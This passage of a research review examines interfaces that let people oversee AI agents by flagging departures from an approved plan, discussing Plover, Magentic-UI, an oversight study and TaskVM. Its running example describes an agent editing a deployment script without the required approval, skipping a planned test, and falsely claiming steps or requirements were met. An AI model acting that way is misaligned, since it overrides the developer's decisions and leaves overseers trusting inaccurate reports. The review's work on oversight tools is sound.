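None of these experiments isolates the reassuring effect of an agent's plan. An experiment could do this by keeping the agent and its results the same and randomly assigning people to see the real plan, no plan, or a placeholder such as "understand the request, do the work, check the result". Eiband and colleagues recommend this kind of placeholder as a baseline for research on explanations. Some of the results would have to be wrong, to measure whether people caught the errors as well as how much they trusted the agent. If people trusted the agent equally with the real plan and the placeholder, but less with no plan,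 the reassurance would come from the presence of a plan rather than its content.

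## Interfaces that show departures from the plan

People often trust a plan without finding its faults, and few follow the agent's work closely afterwards. An interface could help by showing them where the agent has departed from the approved plan. This would still let the agent depart from the plan, whereas an executor that refuses any action outside the plan would not.

### What a deviation display needs

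To show deviations, an interface needs:

- a saved copy of the approved plan that the agent can't rewrite
- a link from each action to the step it belongs to
- a list of the actions that belong to no step and the steps that have no action
- a reason for each change

In the date-filter example, the saved copy would still contain "write a failing test" even if the agent had deleted that step from its own list. The comparison might then look like this:

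| Deviation | How it would appear | Reason the agent might give |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a second file | An action with no step | The shared query file didn't accept dates |
| Changed the deployment script | An action with no step | The filter would fail on the live site otherwise |
| Wrote no test | A step with no action | The existing tests already cover the page |
| Didn't ask about the script | A step with no action | The change was small |

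The developer could check the first reason by opening the query file. The reason for the missing test is poor, but the developer would learn from it where the agent went wrong.

Linking actions to steps is difficult. If the model makes the links, it can put the second edit under "edit one file", and the list won't show the deviation. The harness could make the links by comparing file names, but only if the plan named the files. Even a correct link is little evidence that the step was done well, since a test run can be linked to the right step without covering the filter, as happened in the earlier example.

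The step about asking the developer first applies only if the agent edits the deployment script, so the interface would have to store it as a rule and flag any edit to the script made before the agent asked. Otherwise the display would raise a false alarm whenever the agent didn't edit the script.

Flagging a departure early also helps. If the display flagged the missing test when the agent started editing, the developer could still ask the agent to write the test and confirm that it fails before making the fix. If the display flagged it only at the end of the run, the developer would have to undo the edit temporarily to see whether a new test fails without it.

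Some shipped products have parts of this, but the documentation for Claude Code, Cursor, Cortex Code and Grok Build describes no built-in check that the finished work matches the approved plan. Other products may do more.

### Plover keeps every version of the plan

Plover is a research prototype for tasks in ordinary desktop programs. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes the steps and a separate executor that carries them out by clicking and typing, using screenshots to follow what is happening.

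The planner divides the plan into completed steps, *C*, and pending steps, *U*. It can revise the pending steps, but every revision must leave the completed ones as they were:

*C* after the revision = *C* before the revision

A revision can change one step, a short sequence of steps, or the whole remaining plan. The user can start a revision by typing a correction, editing the pending steps, or drawing on a screenshot to mark the correct button. After a typed correction or a drawing, Plover shows the proposed plan beside the current one with a summary of the differences, and the user decides whether to accept the proposed plan.

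Plover can also start a revision itself when the agent seems stuck. It looks for repeated actions and compares a compact fingerprint of each screenshot with that of the previous one. If the actions repeat and the screen barely changes over several steps, Plover stops the current step, marks it as failed and proposes a recovery step with a short reason. It requires both signs because an agent may repeat an action for good reason, and an unchanged screen may only mean that a page is loading.

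The interface keeps approved revisions in a branching history and labels each with its cause, such as a new instruction from the user. Users can find a deleted step in an earlier version, which isn't possible when each update replaces the old list.

This gives Plover a saved plan and a reason for each change, but its automatic check detects a lack of progress, not departures from the plan. In the date-filter example, each of the agent's edits changed something, so a check like Plover's would not have been triggered, and the developer would have had to notice the extra edits in the activity feed.

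If the executor wrongly reports a step as complete, later revisions will keep it in the completed list because the history can't be changed. The history also omits work that a user does by hand after taking over the agent's desktop, which Plover doesn't yet add to the plan.

#### The repair experiment

Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed. Working without help, Plover completed 12 of them, partly completed 10 and failed 16. They then reran the other 26 with a person stepping in when needed.

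| Result without help | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success with help | Failure with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

23 of the 26 tasks improved, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task. Most interventions were brief. A typical one was an instruction to use the supplier menu on the left instead of the archived list. Even marking up a screenshot took less than 30 seconds.

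The person who intervened was the paper's first author, who knew the system far better than an ordinary user would, so Venkatesan and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on what this kind of repair can achieve. They wanted to find out whether a person could repair the failures at all, and did not measure how often ordinary users would notice them.

Some of the improvement may also have come from running the tasks again. Plover had already completed 12 tasks that another agent had failed, and agents often get different results on repeated runs. The main text reports no second run of the 26 tasks without help, so we can't tell how many would have improved anyway.

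The tasks that still failed with help suggest that how soon a user sees a deviation matters. In 12 of the 26 cases the agent had drifted from the task, and in four of those the drift came from an earlier planning error. Those four included two of the three failed tasks. By the time anyone stepped in, the mistakes had spread across several steps, and correcting the latest one wasn't enough.

### Magentic-UI groups actions under steps

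In Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, the user helps write the plan. The lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows a list of steps (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). The user can edit the list directly or ask for changes in the chat, and work begins only after the user accepts it.

The lead agent gives each step to a specialised agent, such as one that browses the web or writes code. It repeatedly judges whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. If it decides to change the plan, it asks the user to approve the new one. A progress bar shows how many steps are complete.

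The interface also groups related actions under a banner for each step. But the lead agent always works on one current step, so an unplanned action would presumably appear under that step's banner rather than in a separate list. When the step is complete, the banner closes and the user has to reopen it to see what happened.

The plans are often too coarse to reveal many departures. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. One of their examples is to find recent papers on a topic and then put their details into a spreadsheet. Almost any web browsing could count as part of finding the papers, so little would register as a deviation.

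#### Simulated and real users

Most of the measurements concern whether a person's involvement improves the agent's results. Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own. It answered 42.6% correctly with a simulated user based on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each question.

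The simulated user with notes commented on the plan, and it supplied the final answer itself on 18% of the questions. The agent asked it for help on only 10% of the questions, which suggests that a little help can make a big difference, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that help from the effects of the comments and answers. It also doesn't show what a real person would notice on the screen.

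Twelve people also tried the system and gave it an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100. Several valued being able to add their own preferences to the plan. Four thought the agent followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes. Three participants asked for changes to the plan to be more visible. Asking users to approve a new plan is apparently not enough if they have to work out what changed.

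### Finding errors in the finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first seems to be the 12-person study described earlier, since the tasks and several quotations match, but this paper adds counts of the errors participants missed.

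In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six affected participants noticed but still didn't reach the right answer.

A plan with the step "find the ticket prices" would probably have hidden this error. The agent visited the right kind of page and ended up with a price, so the step would have looked complete. The interface would have revealed the error only if it showed that the agent had guessed the price instead of searching for it.

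#### Three ways of summarising a run

The second study compared three kinds of summary of completed runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a short written account with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For the museum or aquarium passes, for example, the agent might have assumed that the family wouldn't bring guests.

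| Summary | Wrong answers that people identified | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Written account | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Showing that an agent kept to a sensible plan can evidently make people less likely to check whether it carried out each step correctly.

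#### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to Magentic-UI's full record of actions. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

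| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when people correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

In this small study, people who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The display didn't make people meaningfully better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, and this is the only difference in the table whose interval excludes zero, though only barely (0.01 to 1.88).

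The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand but deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. An interface that showed departures from the plan using the model's own links and completion marks could mislead people in the same way, by presenting a false claim as if it had been checked.

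The new display might have done better if participants hadn't been free to browse the web. Many worked out the answer for themselves, which could have reduced the difference in accuracy. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

Participants liked the list of assumptions, which is close to a list of unplanned decisions. In one task, the agent chose the most common dog breed. This broke no step of the plan, but the user might well have wanted a different breed. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed actions tends to leave out.

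### Protecting facts instead of steps

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) argues that users care less about an agent's steps than about what it changes. If someone postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, but a flight booking may have to stay as it is. A list of steps doesn't usually mention the booking.

Their prototype, TaskVM, shows three kinds of information about a task:

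- the **desired state**, meaning the values the user wants
- the **preserved state**, meaning the facts that have to stay the same
- the **observed state**, meaning what the applications currently show

The task is complete only if the observed state matches the desired state and the preserved facts are unchanged. A separate verifier checks this from new screenshots, so the agent doing the work can't declare success on its own.

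This separation has limits. In the experiments, the verifier and the agent doing the work both ran on GPT-5.6-sol, so they could make the same mistake. The verifier also sees only what an application displays. A booking page may show a new date even if the airline's own system hasn't processed the change.

Unlike Plover, which protects the history of the plan, TaskVM protects facts in the applications that the agent uses. In the date-filter example, the developer could mark the deployment script as protected. Any change to it would then count as a failure, whichever step the agent listed the edit under, so nobody would need to match actions to steps to catch the most serious deviation.

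Checking the finished files wouldn't replace the plan, though. The files could show that a test exists, but not that it failed before the agent edited the code. The developer would still need a record of the steps to check their order. Yang and colleagues note that one system could include both kinds of protection.

The user also has to think of the facts worth protecting, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge takes effort. A developer might protect the deployment script but not think of the shared query file, in which case TaskVM wouldn't treat an edit to that file as a violation.

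#### What the tests of TaskVM found

TaskVM met every applicable requirement in 21 of 36 automated tasks, compared with 18 for an agent without TaskVM and 17 for an agent that first wrote an ordinary plan. The differences are small, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent without it. The extra time includes setting up and updating the display and checking the results.

In a separate study, 37 people supervised recorded runs using both TaskVM and a chat interface, with the agent's behaviour kept the same in both. On seven-point scales, trust averaged 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat, and people's sense of control over recovery averaged 5.56 and 4.63, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

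The evidence that people understood the situation better is weaker. They answered 85% of questions about it correctly with TaskVM and 73% with the chat, but only eight people answered such questions with both interfaces, and the paired difference wasn't significant. The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy was 13 percentage points with TaskVM and 26 with the chat, but this comparison is also based on only about 20 responses per interface.

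The study also scored whether people's own interventions achieved the right result. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. This pattern would be extremely unlikely if success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other. It may have come from the study design, such as which tasks people received with each interface, so the equal totals are poor evidence that the interfaces are equally good.

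The study shows that people trusted TaskVM more, but not that their trust was better calibrated. Because the alternative was a chat, the study also doesn't show whether protecting facts works better than showing a plan.

TaskVM also deals with what happens after a user notices a deviation. It separates actions into those the agent can fully undo, those it can only compensate for (for example, by sending a correction after a mistaken message), and those it can't reverse. Eleven of the 37 participants used undo in TaskVM, compared with two in the chat. Most of those uses were in tasks that hadn't called for an undo. In the date-filter example, the developer could easily restore the old deployment script before anyone used the changed one, but undoing a faulty deployment might be much harder.

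### Interruptions, reading time and harmless changes

None of these studies compares the same plan display with and without marked deviations, so the evidence on the drawbacks of marking them is indirect. It suggests that people judge interruptions by their purpose. Six of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to approve a revised plan after asking for the revision themselves. But several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was unclear, and two preferred to get those questions all at once.

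A deviation display also gives people more to read. Even with the improved version of Magentic-UI, participants in the third oversight study found the amount of information overwhelming. People took a median of 85 seconds to intervene with TaskVM and 66 seconds in the chat, but the difference varied widely and wasn't statistically reliable. Venkatesan and colleagues expect that for short or routine tasks, the work of inspecting a plan may outweigh the benefit.

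Alerts about harmless changes could do the most damage, because they teach people to ignore the display. Another test of Plover suggests how common such alerts might be. The researchers recorded 25 sequences of actions, had a model describe each as a task, and asked Plover to plan those tasks. Nearly all the planned steps were specific enough to carry out (0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the plans scored only 0.62 for including the same phases of work as the original sequences, and 0.41 for putting them in the same order.

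Some of those plans may have been poor, but others may have reached the same result by a different route. An interface that flagged every difference in the order of steps would flag both. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many permission prompts, and people might also read deviation alerts less carefully after seeing many of them.

One answer is to interrupt people only for some deviations. Magentic-UI uses a similar approach for approving actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The interface requires approval for actions that are always irreversible, allows those that never are, and uses a language model to judge the rest.

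A better rule would be to stop the agent before it breaks an explicit condition, and to record other deviations without stopping it. A filter based only on irreversibility might let the agent edit the deployment script, because a file edit is easy to undo, even though the developer had reserved that decision. Under the better rule, the developer in the date-filter example would get one interruption, about the deployment script. The interface could show a notice about the missing test when the agent began editing, and include the change to the second file, with the reason for it, in the final list.
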